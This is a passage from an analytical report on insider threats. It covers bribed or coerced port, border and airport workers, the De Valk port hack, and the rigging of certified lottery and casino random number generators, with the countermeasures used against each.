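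De Valk still depended on people inside the ports. In Rotterdam, prosecutors wrote of "possible corrupt port contacts" who helped the group see when containers arrived and left, but investigators never established exactly how the group got the data. In Antwerp, the insider was an office clerk, who told Belgian police that someone had offered her 10,000 euros to put a USB stick into her work computer. That was half the lowest price Europol had found for a single code. The stick installed malware that let De Valk use the computer remotely. He could open the terminal's container-management program, which would have let him generate PIN codes himself, according to the Dutch security firm Northwave.

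The malware was in place from 18 September 2020 until at least 24 April 2021. De Valk boasted to his associates that he had "total control", including the power to issue access passes, according to The Record's *Dutch court sentences hacker who used port systems to smuggle cocaine*. But Paganini (2026), in *Dutch court convicts hacker who exploited port networks for drug trafficking*, quotes findings in the court documents that the attackers repeatedly tried to take over an administrator's account and probably failed. The lower court noted no evidence that De Valk had taken part in any trafficking attempt after the Antwerp hack. A British security consultant who reviewed the attack for OCCRP called it fairly unskilled and said it would have set off plenty of alerts if the port had configured its systems to detect it.

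The clerk gave De Valk access that he apparently couldn't get from his own desk, even though the sums and the hacking can make him look like the key figure. She was already logged in to the terminal's computers, which were protected by passwords that kept outsiders off.

A Dutch court sentenced De Valk to ten years in prison in 2022. He claimed that he was researching a video game and had sold criminals only bad information, a defence the court dismissed as "completely implausible". In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reduced the sentence to seven years, partly because the appeal had taken so long. It upheld the findings that he had hacked the Antwerp terminal and helped bring in 210 kg of cocaine in a container of wine. He has appealed again. A Belgian court convicted the clerk separately.

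### Workers who say no

Jan Janse, who heads the seaport police in Rotterdam, told OCCRP that when a worker refuses, recruiters come back with the money a second and perhaps a third time, for instance while the worker is out shopping. In some cases they then say, "We know where your kids are going to school."

On this account, a bribe and a threat are two stages of the same approach. In the American espionage cases, by contrast, coercion was rare. One likely reason is that a foreign intelligence service wants a spy to keep working willingly for years, whereas a drug gang may need a clerk for 15 seconds. Gangs also live near the people they threaten.

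The World Customs Organization's *Unprecedented scale of criminal infiltration of global cargo supply chains* (2025) describes insiders as working with gangs "either under duress or for profit", but doesn't estimate how many fall into each group. In Ecuador, where traffickers loaded 30 per cent of the cocaine that authorities found in containers in 2023 and 2024, many port and shipping workers have lost their lives. Some had given in to pressure or temptation and others were bystanders, so the deaths don't show how often gangs kill people for refusing to help. The EU Drugs Agency's *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026) also reports intimidation and violence against key staff.

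It is hard to improve much on these general statements, because workers on trial have good reason to claim they acted out of fear, and those who are truly frightened may never speak to the police.

A worker who has taken money once and wants to stop is probably in more danger than one who refused at the start. He can't report the gang without confessing, much as Joyce Mitchell couldn't report Richard Matt at Clinton prison, and the gang may already have promised his help to somebody else. The appeal court convicted De Valk of attempted extortion for threatening a man's relatives over missing cocaine and demanding 1.2 million euros, which gives an idea of how such disputes go.

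Background checks and better pay do little for staff who are being threatened. Removing access that staff don't need should help more, because a gang has no reason to threaten a clerk who can't see the codes.

### An officer with a lane

A customs or border officer can help traffickers by letting their vehicles through, without giving them any data. At an American land crossing, an officer in a booth checks each driver's documents, asks a few questions and either lets the car through or sends it for a full search. Leonard George did this job at San Ysidro, between Tijuana and San Diego. Prosecutors said that from late 2021 he told traffickers when he was on duty and which lane he was working, and that they then had about an hour to get a car to his booth. According to messages in the case, he received $17,000 per vehicle for one group of four vehicles. A jury convicted him in 2024, and he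 was sentenced to 23 years in prison.

George was using a power that the job requires. Officers have to wave most cars through or the queue would never move, so the record of a bribed decision looks like the record of an ordinary one. The Antwerp clerk's USB stick at least left traces that forensic examiners could find later. (Arrest figures for US border staff give a better idea than one trial of how common such officers are.)

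The obvious remedy is to make the officer's decision less final, for example by searching a random sample of cars after they pass the booth. If officers George didn't know had searched a random 2 per cent of the cars he waved through, the chance of catching at least one of 50 loads would have been about 64 per cent. This works only if nobody involved can influence the sample, and a study of Madagascar's customs found signs that corrupt inspectors and brokers had got round a random assignment.

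### Replacing the code

Anyone who learned a container's PIN code could use it to collect the container. In Rotterdam, the shipping line emailed the code to the customer, and companies often shared it widely, according to Maritime Professional's *Port of Rotterdam Rolls Out New Container Security System* (2024). Rotterdam and Antwerp have now replaced the PIN code with a digital right of collection tied to a particular company.

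Rotterdam uses a system called the Secure Chain to control who can collect a container. When a shipping line brings in a container of bananas, for example, it uses Portbase, the port's shared computer platform, to pass the right to collect it to the fruit importer. The importer passes the right to a freight forwarder, who passes it to a haulage firm. Only that firm can tell the terminal that it is coming. When its lorry arrives, the gate compares an identification number on the driver's card with the one registered in Portbase. A clerk at the shipping line therefore can't help another driver collect the container by selling him its details. All deep-sea terminals on the Maasvlakte, Rotterdam's outer harbour, had introduced the card check by June 2025, according to Transport Journal's *Maasvlakte completes secure chain rollout* (2025).

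The port introduced the system by region of origin, starting with containers from Latin America on 31 March 2024. The last intercontinental routes, from the Far East and Oceania, followed in February 2025. By then the Secure Chain had handled more than 1.1 million containers, according to Portbase's *End to fraud-sensitive PIN codes for all intercontinental import containers* (2025). Janse says in the same piece that the measures have made the port "substantially more secure", but Portbase runs much of the system and gives no figures for fraud.

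Antwerp calls its system Certified Pick up. Seatrade Maritime News explains that the platform creates an encrypted key for a container only once the carrier collecting it has been identified, so there is little time to steal or sell the key. Customs and police can see which companies took part in each collection. The port originally announced a start date of 1 January 2021, but *No more pin codes in Antwerp* (Büeler, 2024) reports that the switch became compulsory on 15 January 2024. Belga News Agency's *New digital platform aims to reduce drug trafficking in port of Antwerp* reports that technical problems during testing led the port to begin with 60 per cent of containers.

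These systems greatly reduce the number of people who can let traffickers collect a container, but some remain. A manager at the forwarder could pass the right to collect it to a trafficker's haulage firm. The chosen haulier could be corrupt, or somebody could bribe or threaten its driver. Someone who admits companies to the platform could let in a front company. More than 1,000 inland transport firms and some 2,000 shippers and forwarders had adapted to the Secure Chain by early 2025, so traffickers still have many companies in which to recruit. In the wine case, De Valk had told his accomplices how to register the container in Portbase, the platform on which the new system mostly runs. Someone with a stolen login at the right company could still transfer the right to collect a container, although the transfer would now leave a record that names the company.

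### Smaller loads and other routes

Seizures in the big northern ports fell sharply in the year the codes disappeared. The World Customs Organization's data can be used to compare cocaine found in containers in each European country with cocaine found in Latin America in containers bound for that country. The total also includes Portugal and the United Kingdom.

| Tonnes of cocaine | Seized in the country, 2023 | 2024 | Seized in Latin America on the way there, 2023 | 2024 |
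|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 115 | 59 | 59 | 67 |
| Netherlands | 59 | 32 | 27 | 34 |
| Germany | 20 | 15 | 19 | 37 |
| Spain | 83 | 72 | 35 | 46 |
| France | 6 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| All seven countries | 311 | 206 | 150 | 194 |

European seizures fell by 34 per cent, but combined seizures on both sides of the Atlantic fell by only 13 per cent. Part of the apparent improvement in Europe may therefore reflect cocaine being intercepted before it got there. Cocaine didn't become scarce, and *The white mirage* (2026), published on the Catalan government's security blog, Notes de Seguretat, reports that prices have fallen in several western European countries.

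Traffickers also seem to have divided their cargo into smaller loads. The Netherlands made 139 container seizures in both years, but the average seizure fell from about 425 kg to 229 kg. In Belgium the number of seizures rose from 120 to 145 while the total weight halved. The World Customs Organization attributes the Belgian change to more frequent, smaller loads hidden in the structure of refrigerated containers. This could be a response to the new release systems, because drugs in a container's walls can leave the port with the legitimate driver, and the gang can recover them after the importer has emptied the container. But smaller loads also limit the loss from any one seizure, so traffickers might have made the change anyway.

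Rotterdam's Secure Chain became compulsory for Latin American cargo on the last day of the first quarter of 2024, after Dutch container seizures had already fallen. Seizures ran at 13 to 17 tonnes a quarter throughout 2023, then dropped to 7 tonnes in that first quarter. Some large customers may have switched to the system early, and one shipping line, Hapag-Lloyd, had stopped issuing PIN codes in 2022, but most of the fall probably had other causes. In its January 2026 report, Europol credited targeted police work and the European Ports Alliance, a partnership of authorities and companies, according to *Europol Report Highlights Shift in Maritime Cocaine Trafficking* (Riehle, 2026).

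The same Europol report describes large-scale displacement. Traffickers drop cocaine at sea for smaller boats to collect, use semi-submersible vessels, and mix the drug into materials such as plastics and textiles, where scanners and dogs struggle to detect it. Portuguese authorities stopped a submarine carrying 10 tonnes off the Azores in the week Europol published the report, according to The Brussels Times' *How powerful gangs find new ways to traffic cocaine into Europe*. Europol had warned in 2023 that secondary ports would probably become targets. French seizures doubled in 2024, and in March 2025 France reported a record 10 tonnes at Dunkirk.

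A better test of the new systems would be to compare how many containers impostors drove away before and after the change. The earlier figure is bound to be unreliable, however. Europol thought in 2023 that victims substantially underreported code fraud, because some drivers unloaded the drugs and then delivered the container to its rightful importer, who had no reason to complain.

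## How have airport workers carried goods around screening?

Ports can inspect only a small share of their containers, but airports search every passenger, so a smuggler does better to look at the doors that staff use. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and their bags each time they fly. A baggage handler usually swipes a badge at a staff entrance and walks in. He has passed a background check and may now and then meet an officer doing random searches. As Chief Judge Srinivasan (2025), in *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration*, describes it, though, people with such badges can usually enter without any physical screening. More than 1.8 million workers have unescorted access to restricted areas of American airports, according to a TSA estimate in GAO's *Airport Worker Screening* (2021). (GAO is the Government Accountability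 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

### Guns in the cabin

In 2014 Mark Henry flew repeatedly from Atlanta to New York with handguns in his carry-on bag. Delta Air Lines had fired him in 2010, so he went through the passenger checkpoint, without the guns. Eugene Harvey, who still handled baggage for Delta, used his badge to bring the guns in through staff entrances. The two arranged by text message to meet beyond the checkpoint, in places such as a men's toilet or a food court, where Henry put the guns in his bag. A third man sold them in New York. The Justice Department's *Former baggage handler sentenced for smuggling loaded firearms onto aircraft* reports that the last load, on 10 December, contained 18 guns, seven of them loaded.

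Federal prosecutors put the total at 135 guns. According to KTLA, the Brooklyn district attorney, Ken Thompson, cited 153 guns and at least 20 flights between May and December, which works out to an average of at most about eight guns a flight. It is less certain how long the scheme lasted. Reuters' *Atlanta baggage handler charged with helping smuggle guns onto flight* (2014) reports that prosecutors said it ran for years. Investigators can count the guns they buy or seize, but earlier trips may have left little trace.

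Investigators uncovered the scheme in New York. An undercover agent bought a gun from one of Henry's accomplices, according to Associated Press' *Georgia Airline Worker Arrested in Gun Smuggling Plot*, and investigators then used Henry's phone, airport video and security records to identify Harvey. None of the published accounts attributes the discovery to a search at the airport. Harvey pleaded guilty, and a federal judge sentenced him to 30 months, to be served at the same time as a five-year sentence in New York.

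The passenger checkpoint worked properly throughout, since Henry had no guns on him when he went through it. If a checkpoint finds 95 of every 100 guns and the staff entrance finds two, a smuggler whose friend has a badge will use the staff entrance, and raising the checkpoint's detection rate to 99 won't stop any of his guns. It may also make the friend's badge more valuable to other smugglers. The checkpoint still stops people who know nobody inside, but its detection rate is a poor measure of how well the airport is protected against people who do.

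### Baggage handlers and screeners for hire

At Dallas/Fort Worth, undercover FBI agents posed as drug traffickers and paid airline workers to put what looked like crystal methamphetamine on passenger flights. The first load, 8 kg, went to Newark in September 2016. By February 2018 the workers had shipped 66 kg for as much as $1,500 to $2,000 per kg, according to WFAA. That would be $132,000 at most, or about $13,000 for each of the ten employees in the first indictment.

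Nelson Pabon, an airline crew chief, told the agents that he got advance notice when dogs would be sniffing baggage for drugs, much as officers at the Baltimore jail had warned a gang leader about searches. He received a sentence of 16 years and 8 months, according to the Justice Department's *Lead Defendant in DFW Airport Drug-Smuggling Ring Sentenced to 16+ Years*. Ten others received sentences ranging from a year and a day to ten years.

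Because the FBI supplied the packages, the case can't show how much real methamphetamine went through the airport, and some of these workers might never have smuggled anything without the offer. It was also a poor test of the dogs, since a dummy substance presumably doesn't smell like the drug. But it shows that a group of workers could put packages on planes for a year and a half without needing to corrupt anyone at the passenger checkpoint.

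In Los Angeles, smugglers took drugs through the checkpoint with the help of screeners. Naral Richardson was a TSA screener until the agency fired him in February 2011. While he had the job, prosecutors said, he let traffickers through his lane for as much as $1,000 a time. He later arranged for screeners still working there to ignore drugs in couriers' suitcases. Couriers and screeners met beforehand so that they would recognise each other and the courier would join the right queue. The Justice Department's *Final Defendant In Scheme That Smuggled Drugs Through TSA Screening Checkpoints* lists five such passages, totalling 45 kg of cocaine, 4 kg of methamphetamine and 22 kg of marijuana. Richardson was the last of seven defendants to be sentenced and got 80 months. Three other former screeners got between 50 and 70 months.

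The largest payments alleged in the indictment were $2,400, according to the Justice Department. For an average load of about 14 kg, that would be about $170 a kilo, around a tenth of the Dallas price. The comparison is rough, because several people may have shared the money and the Dallas workers had to get the parcels on to a plane. Still, a screener who only has to look away for a few seconds is apparently cheap to bribe. The scheme also depended on the courier choosing the lane, so assigning passengers to lanes at random would have made it much harder.

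The problem continued in Los Angeles after a few prosecutions. In 2020, another TSA officer there, Michael Williams, took $8,000 from undercover investigators to carry what he thought was methamphetamine through the airport, and he was sentenced to 70 months in prison (Justice Department's *Former TSA Officer Sentenced to Nearly 6 Years in Federal Prison*).

The largest alleged scheme was in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Justice Department's *Twelve Current And Former TSA And Airport Employees Indicted* (2017) describes charges that the group moved about 20 tons of cocaine through the airport between 1998 and 2016, in suitcases containing at least 8 to 15 kg each. At those weights, that would be one to three suitcases a week for 18 years. These are prosecutors' claims, and the total must involve a good deal of estimation.

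### A laptop in Mogadishu

On 2 February 2016 a bomb hidden in a laptop blew a hole in a Daallo Airlines plane 20 minutes after it left Mogadishu for Djibouti. It killed the man who had carried it aboard, Abdullahi Abdisalam Borleh, but none of the other 74 passengers and crew. The militant group al-Shabab claimed responsibility.

Airport security officials released a surveillance video in which one airport worker takes the laptop and hands it to a second, who gives it to Borleh. VOA's *10 Convicted for Somali Passenger Plane Bomb* identifies the first worker as Abdiwali Mahmud Maow and describes him as a member of al-Shabab. He had been a senior security officer at the airport, according to DW's *Military court in Mogadishu sentences plane bombers to life*, and the court convicted him of preparing the laptop. He and the attack's alleged organiser, who was tried in his absence, received life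 sentences. Eight others received six months to four years for their part in the plot.

If the verdict is right, Maow knew what was in the laptop. Neither report says what the second worker knew or whether he was among those convicted. He may have belonged to the group, taken a bribe, or thought he was doing a colleague a favour, like Gene Palmer at Clinton prison, who apparently didn't know that the meat he delivered had hacksaw blades in it.

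Unlike the Daallo bomber, the smugglers in the American cases needed the plane to land safely. After the Atlanta arrests, Thompson said that people who could put guns on a plane could easily have put a bomb on one. The same route would plainly have worked for a bomb, but it is less obvious that someone who would carry guns for money would also help kill everyone on board.

The Dallas case suggests that a worker might help a terrorist without knowing it. Pabon considered carrying explosives after the agents told him that they were inert and wouldn't go off in flight, though he had only the agents' word for this. He also told two other workers that they would earn more for explosives than for drugs. A terrorist would need the same workers to believe a reassuring story about a package or not ask what was in it, and they had already taken money to carry packages they hadn't checked.

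### The price of searching everyone

The obvious remedy is to search workers as thoroughly as passengers. In 2008 the TSA used $15 million from Congress to compare this with searching workers at random, but it ran the trial at only seven of about 450 airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) concluded that the design was too weak to show which method was more cost-effective.

After the Atlanta case, the TSA's Aviation Security Advisory Committee judged that searching every worker would be expensive and would do little to reduce overall risk, according to The Week's *Most airport workers get to skip security*. The committee's members represent groups that security rules affect, so some of them had an interest in that conclusion. By then, Atlanta, Miami and Orlando were the only American airports that put their workers through full security. In *Americas Airports The Threat From Within* (2017),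 the staff of a House subcommittee complained that the other airports couldn't show that their existing checks on employees worked.

In 2020 the TSA estimated that screening all workers would cost $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion to set up and $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion a year to run. The running cost is about $1,400 to $1,700 a year for each of the 1.8 million workers. It covers metal detectors, X-ray machines, explosives tests, dogs, staff and the value of the time workers would spend queuing.

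The TSA also declared the plan feasible, but GAO found that the agency had considered only whether the measures were possible "in an unconstrained environment". Some airports have no spare room for a checkpoint, and others have limits on the weight of equipment they can install. The TSA had also relied on the experience of the largest airports. At a small airport, the same worker may cross the security line many times a day, and searching him each time could take up much of his shift.

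The TSA prefers random searches combined with better vetting, which it says reduce risk to a similar degree for less money. Whether this is right depends on the crime. Suppose a worker has a 10 per cent chance of a search each time he enters. Someone who makes 20 trips with guns, as Harvey reportedly did, has an 88 per cent chance of at least one search (1 − 0.9²⁰). Someone who brings in a single bomb has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. Random searches therefore look like a good answer to smuggling rings and a weak one to an attack like the Daallo bombing, unless the risk of a search deters the helper. (The 10 per cent is invented, and a worker who sees the searchers in time can turn back. Evidence from real programmes of random checks comes later.)

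In March 2020 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for airlines and airports, published a revised standard that requires screening for everyone who enters restricted areas, including staff. That June the United States formally notified the organization that American airports would depart from the standard, arguing that their several layers of security achieve the same result. That claim is difficult to verify. Four months earlier, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020) had found that the TSA's insider-threat programme had no performance goals, which made it hard for the agency to tell whether its approach was working.

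### The airports go to court

In October 2020 the TSA proposed a compromise that would require the largest airports to search workers at random as they entered certain secured areas and to buy equipment to detect explosives. It asked only airport operators for comments. It heard from 170 of them and from trade associations, and nearly all had concerns.

Many operators thought the TSA should search workers itself, as it does passengers. The TSA replied that airport security is a "shared responsibility". A trade association argued that airports couldn't afford the rule so soon after the pandemic, that the agency had no legal power to impose it, and that the law required public consultation. The TSA answered the last point by citing its own regulations, which let it amend airports' security programmes after consulting only the operators. It made few substantive changes, though it allowed airports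 to use scanners that don't require physical contact and to keep existing searches that met the new standard. The rule took effect in September 2023.

Several cities that run airports sued, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. Srinivasan wrote that an agency can't use its own regulations to escape a law that requires public consultation. He added that the workers who would be searched might have had useful comments. The court did not decide whether the TSA had the power to make airports do the searching, or whether the rule was good. Because dropping the searches might endanger flights, the court delayed the effect of its decision until the TSA either adopted a new rule properly or decided it didn't need one.

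That October the TSA said it would write a new rule, according to *Security Policy Alert* (2025), a bulletin from the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE). Until it does, airports must continue the searches they were doing on the day of the ruling, but they don't have to buy the explosives-detection equipment, which had been due in April 2026. AAAE had long opposed the equipment requirement as costly and as a duplicate of the TSA's work. It has a point about duplication, since the TSA's random searches can include testing workers' belongings for traces of explosives. But with their own machines, airports could test workers at times and doors where no TSA team is present, so the case for the machines depends on how often TSA teams are there.

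In December 2025 the TSA also proposed new rules on trusted agents, the people who handle applications for airport badges, and on checking applicants' Social Security numbers. AAAE reported that airports had until 26 January 2026 to comment. These measures could make it harder to get a badge under a false identity, though Harvey's badge was genuine.

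## Who can rig a certified random number generator?

People who build or test lottery and casino machines can change what a machine does while its certificate remains valid. Airport smugglers, by contrast, bypassed the screening machines and left them working.

A random number generator is a device or program that produces numbers nobody should be able to predict. Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery* explains how the lottery computers that Eddie Tipton rigged were supposed to work. A Geiger counter measured radiation in the surrounding air, and its reading became the seed, or starting number. An algorithm called the Mersenne Twister then turned the seed into winning numbers. The algorithm always gives the same numbers for the same seed, so all the unpredictability comes from the Geiger counter.

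### What a certificate covers

A laboratory usually examines a generator before a lottery or casino uses it. Gaming Laboratories International's *Randomness Report for the Witzeal_RNG*, a typical example, covers only software verification, a review of the source code and statistical tests. AGCO's *Software Random Number Generator* lists some of the tests that Ontario's gambling regulator requires. A frequency test counts how often each number comes up, a runs test checks for odd streaks, and a serial correlation test checks for links between one number and the next. The results must fall within the range expected from a fair generator 99 per cent of the time.

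After approval, a lottery can put tamper-evident seals on the machine and have witnesses watch the draw. Witnesses can see balls being mixed, but they see only the result of a computer draw. According to the trade magazine Public Gaming, electronic draws typically take place behind closed doors.

Numbers can pass all the statistical tests and still be known to somebody in advance. Suppose a lottery draws one digit every evening. An insider rolls a fair ten-sided die 1,000 times at home, stores the results in the machine and keeps a copy. The list begins 4, 0, 7, 7, 2. Each digit appears about 100 times and no digit tends to follow another, so the list is as likely to pass the tests as any other rolls of a fair die. But the insider knows that the third evening's digit will be 7. The tests only compare the numbers with each other, so they can't detect a second copy. If an algorithm generates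 the list, the insider can keep the secret seed instead of a copy. The seed takes up much less space, and the algorithm can recreate the whole list from it.

A certificate therefore protects players only if the certified generator is the one that runs, the specification rules out the method used to rig it, and someone independent oversees the people who check it.

### The security director's three dates

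Tipton was information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, a non-profit that runs shared lottery games. He wrote the software for the random number generators the association built, and 37 US states and territories used its generators, according to Fortune (2015).

Freymiller (2016), in *Criminal Complaint*, sets out what a consultant found when he examined three of these machines in Wisconsin. Someone had replaced a program file with a modified version, which took over from the normal generator if three conditions held:

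- It was day 147, 327 or 363 of the year (27 May, 23 November or 29 December, except in leap years).
- The draw took place after 8 p.m.
- The day was a Wednesday or a Saturday.

The modified file then calculated its seeds from things Tipton could know beforehand, such as the machine's name and the range of numbers in the game. The night before such a draw, he set a test computer to the right date and time and ran the program over and over. For one Hot Lotto draw, Forgrave writes, this reduced 10,939,383 possible combinations to a few hundred. If there were 300, a ticket with one of them was about 36,000 times as likely to win as a ticket in a fair draw, and playing all 300 guaranteed a win.

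Tipton gave the numbers to his brother Tommy, a justice of the peace in Texas, and to his best friend, the businessman Robert Rhodes. These are the main draws:

| Date | Game | Prize | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2005 | Colorado lottery | $568,990 | Paid on Tommy Tipton's ticket |
| 29 December 2007 | Wisconsin Megabucks | $783,258 after tax | Paid to a company Rhodes set up |
| 29 December 2010 | Wisconsin Megabucks | – | Rhodes had the numbers but didn't play them |
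| 29 December 2010 | Hot Lotto, ticket sold in Iowa | $16.5 million | Never paid |
| 23 November 2011 | Hot Lotto, ticket sold in Oklahoma | $644,478 | Paid to a contact of Tommy Tipton |

Tipton later admitted fixing a draw in Kansas too. In Wisconsin, the consultant identified four draws from December 2007 to December 2010 that met the conditions. Megabucks held 314 draws in that period, so the other 310 were presumably random. Schneier (2016), in *Hacking Lottery Machines*, highlights this rarity because an audit on an ordinary day would have found nothing wrong. Even an auditor who chose 29 December would have seen six ordinary-looking numbers.

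### A ticket nobody would claim

Tipton bought the $16.5 million ticket himself at a petrol station in Des Moines, although the association's employees were not allowed to play. For almost a year nobody claimed the prize. Then a Canadian lawyer phoned with the ticket's serial number and said he had bought it, but he wrongly described the clothes he had worn at the time. He later admitted that he was acting for a client who wanted to stay anonymous. Iowa's rules forbid anonymous claims. Less than two hours before the deadline, a law firm presented the ticket for a trust whose beneficiary was a company in Belize. The lottery refused to pay, and the state opened an investigation.

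In October 2014 investigators released a video of a hooded man buying the ticket. A Maine Lottery employee recognised the voice as that of Tipton, who had once spent a week in the employee's office carrying out a security audit. Tipton's colleagues in Iowa recognised it too. Police arrested him in January 2015.

At his trial, prosecutors argued that he had used a thumb drive to put a rootkit (malicious software that hides itself) on a draw computer in November 2010, when he was in the draw room with two colleagues. The jury convicted him, although prosecutors had no rootkit to show them. The old draw computers had been wiped, and the case was circumstantial, according to NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal*.

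Forgrave reports that the rootkit theory was wrong. After the trial, a caller from Texas told prosecutors about Tommy's Colorado win, and they began looking for other suspicious jackpots. One led to Wisconsin, which still had its machines in storage. In January 2016 investigators there sent Iowa a 21-line summary of the malicious code. The consultant reran the four draws on the original machines and got exactly the winning numbers.

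The draw room had a two-person rule and cameras, but these could protect only against tampering in the room, and Tipton had apparently rigged the software before it got there. Iowa's Supreme Court dismissed the tampering charge in June 2017 because the state had taken too long to bring it, according to a summary by Midpage (2017). Tipton confessed that month in a plea deal and received a sentence of up to 25 years. The Gazette reports that he also had to pay $2.2 million in restitution. He got parole in 2022, after suing Iowa and alleging that he had been pressured to plead guilty to crimes he hadn't committed.

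### The file that passed and the file that ran

The modified file in Wisconsin was not the one that the association had sent for outside verification. It is less certain how Tipton made the switch. Rhodes, who was cooperating with prosecutors, told them Tipton had said that he compiled the code (turned it into a program the machine could run) in front of a camera while an external auditor watched online, and swapped in his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the genuine one.

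A checksum is a short number calculated from a file and used to detect changes to it. If a checksum just added up the digits, 314 and 224 would both give 8, and a forger could easily find a match. Modern cryptographic checksums make this extremely hard. Rhodes didn't say which kind the auditor used, and Tipton may have been boasting. NBC Chicago reports only that the code went in after a security firm had approved the generator. The auditor could have guarded against either method by compiling the approved source code on a separate computer and comparing the result with the file in the machine on the day of a draw.

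Some current rules would have prohibited the trick if anyone had enforced them on the file in use. AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* bans code for cheating and requires independent reviewers not directly involved in developing the device. US federal rules for bingo-type machines on tribal land, reproduced by LegalFix, forbid any two generators from producing the same stream of numbers, which is what Tipton's test computer did. It is unclear whether the association's machines had to meet a similar rule in 2005.

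The third safeguard, an independent check on the people doing the checking, was missing. Tipton wrote the software, was responsible for its security, and sometimes had remote access to Wisconsin's machines for maintenance. He also attended some of that lottery's security audits. After his arrest the association bought new equipment and divided up these duties. Even so, a 2015 memo that emerged in a lawsuit showed that its security officers lacked confidence in the generators and had recommended suspending some games.

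### The inspector's laptop

Ron Harris worked in the technology division of the Nevada Gaming Control Board, which regulates casinos. Nevada regulators may inspect slot machines on the casino floor to check that they still contain the approved program. The Las Vegas Sun reports that Harris secretly wrote a program for the laptops that field agents used for these checks. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the program installed a cheat that made the machine pay a jackpot after someone bet a particular sequence of coins.

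A slot machine could therefore be running exactly the certified program until an honest agent came to check it. No regulator would approve a secret jackpot sequence, so the specification wasn't at fault. The agents relied on the laptop to check whether a machine was clean, and evidently nobody tested the laptop independently of Harris. Nevada's technical standards describe a type of memory that can't be altered while installed in a machine (Nevada Gaming Control Board). Such memory would have prevented the laptop from changing the program, although someone with a key to the cabinet could still swap the chip.

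By late 1994 Harris had also found a way to predict the results of some electronic games of keno, which is similar to a lottery, without altering the machines. That December he and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 in Las Vegas in under five minutes. They were caught the next month in Atlantic City, New Jersey, when McNeal tried to collect $100,000 and casino executives became suspicious. Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating in Nevada and received a seven-year sentence. He made serious allegations against several colleagues, but the state attorney general's office found them unsubstantiated, according to a letter in the same newspaper.

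In the keno scheme, the game ran the certified program, so comparing its files with the certified version would have found nothing. The weakness was in the approved design, which let someone who knew the source code predict the results. Ontario's rules now require a mechanism to prevent people from determining the generator's seeds.

### Paint in the ping-pong balls

On 24 April 1980 Pennsylvania's daily three-digit lottery drew 666 on live television. The announcer, Nick Perry, had arranged for a colleague to inject latex paint into every ball except the 4s and 6s, so that the heavier balls stayed down when the machines blew air. A stagehand swapped the weighted balls in before the draw and out afterwards, and the colleague burned them.

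There are eight three-digit combinations made up only of 4s and 6s. A fair draw would produce one of the eight 0.8 per cent of the time, but the paint made it almost certain. Perry's accomplices bought large numbers of tickets on all eight. Rumours and the odd pattern of sales exposed the scheme, and the following year a jury convicted Perry and Edward Plevel, a lottery official. The Christian Science Monitor's *Men who bilked lottery sentenced in Pennsylvania* puts the fraud at more than $1 million, out of a record payout of $3.5 million.

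The genuine balls were probably fine, but they weren't in the machines during the draw. The trick clearly violated the requirement that every ball have an equal chance, and weighing the balls would have revealed it. The station kept the equipment in a room with two locks. Perry had one key and Plevel had the other, so their collusion defeated the two-person control. A retired member of the public was there as a witness, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Most state lotteries are clean, but some corruption is seeping in* calls this a symbolic gesture.

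Nevada's current keno rules require at least two people to inspect the balls before use and sign a record of the result, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Minimum Internal Control Standards* (2023). The rule is sensible, but two colluding insiders, such as Perry and Plevel, could both sign a false record.

In April 2008, TribLive's *666 an infamous mark of state lottery fix in 1980* described the Pennsylvania case as the only known fixing scandal in an American state lottery. Rhodes had claimed his Wisconsin jackpot two months earlier. The article also quotes the head of Tipton's association as saying that lotteries had stopped using ping-pong balls for big jackpots because people could tamper with them.

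### What a proof of the code would have caught

A formal proof could have covered every date at once, including the three that an auditor was unlikely to test. Suppose a simplified lottery has 12 possible Geiger readings and four winning combinations. The specification could require that, on every date, exactly three readings produce each combination. An unrigged program meets this requirement. With code like Tipton's, all 12 readings on 29 December would produce the combination he had calculated, so there could be no valid proof that the program met the specification, however well he hid the code.

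If the specification required only that each number come up about equally often over several years, code like Tipton's could meet it, because the rigged draws were rare and their numbers looked normal.

The keno program might have passed even the stricter version. A program can treat all seeds fairly and still let someone who understands it work out the seed from earlier results or from the time the machine was switched on. Cryptographers have designed generators whose output they can prove is infeasible to predict. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard and that the seed stays secret, so they don't apply when an insider can read or choose the seed.

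A proof of the file that Tipton's association submitted would probably have been correct, but it wouldn't have applied to the file in Wisconsin. To catch the difference, the machine would have had to check a proof of the program it was about to run. As with any proof-checking hardware, people would still have had to install and maintain the checker. If Harris had been in charge of testing it, he could have tampered with it as he did with the laptops.

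The proof must also assume that the Geiger counter is genuine and that nobody has replaced it with a recording. For a ball machine, the equivalent is that all the balls weigh the same. Someone has to check the weights immediately before the draw. In Pennsylvania, Plevel was the official assigned to prevent tampering.

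## How do controlled goods get past export licensing?

An export licence covers goods as described and a named buyer, much as the certificate for Tipton's lottery machines covered the file his association had submitted. The actual shipment may contain different goods or end up somewhere else.

A government that controls exports publishes a list of goods that need a licence, usually defined by technical limits such as a chip's computing speed. To export something on the list, a company applies for a licence, stating what the goods are and who will use them (the end user). Officials read the application, sometimes ask an embassy to look into the buyer, and then approve or refuse it. After delivery, an officer may visit the buyer to see whether the goods are still there, but such visits are rare. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the American system,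 reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

Licensing officials depend on papers written by the exporter's own staff, and sometimes they don't see those. The US requires no licence to send advanced AI servers to Malaysia or Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A seller who names a buyer in either country doesn't have to apply, so the only people likely to question the sale are the compliance staff of the seller and its suppliers. A smuggler therefore has more reason to seek help inside the exporting company than to bribe a government official.

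### Nine axes described as two

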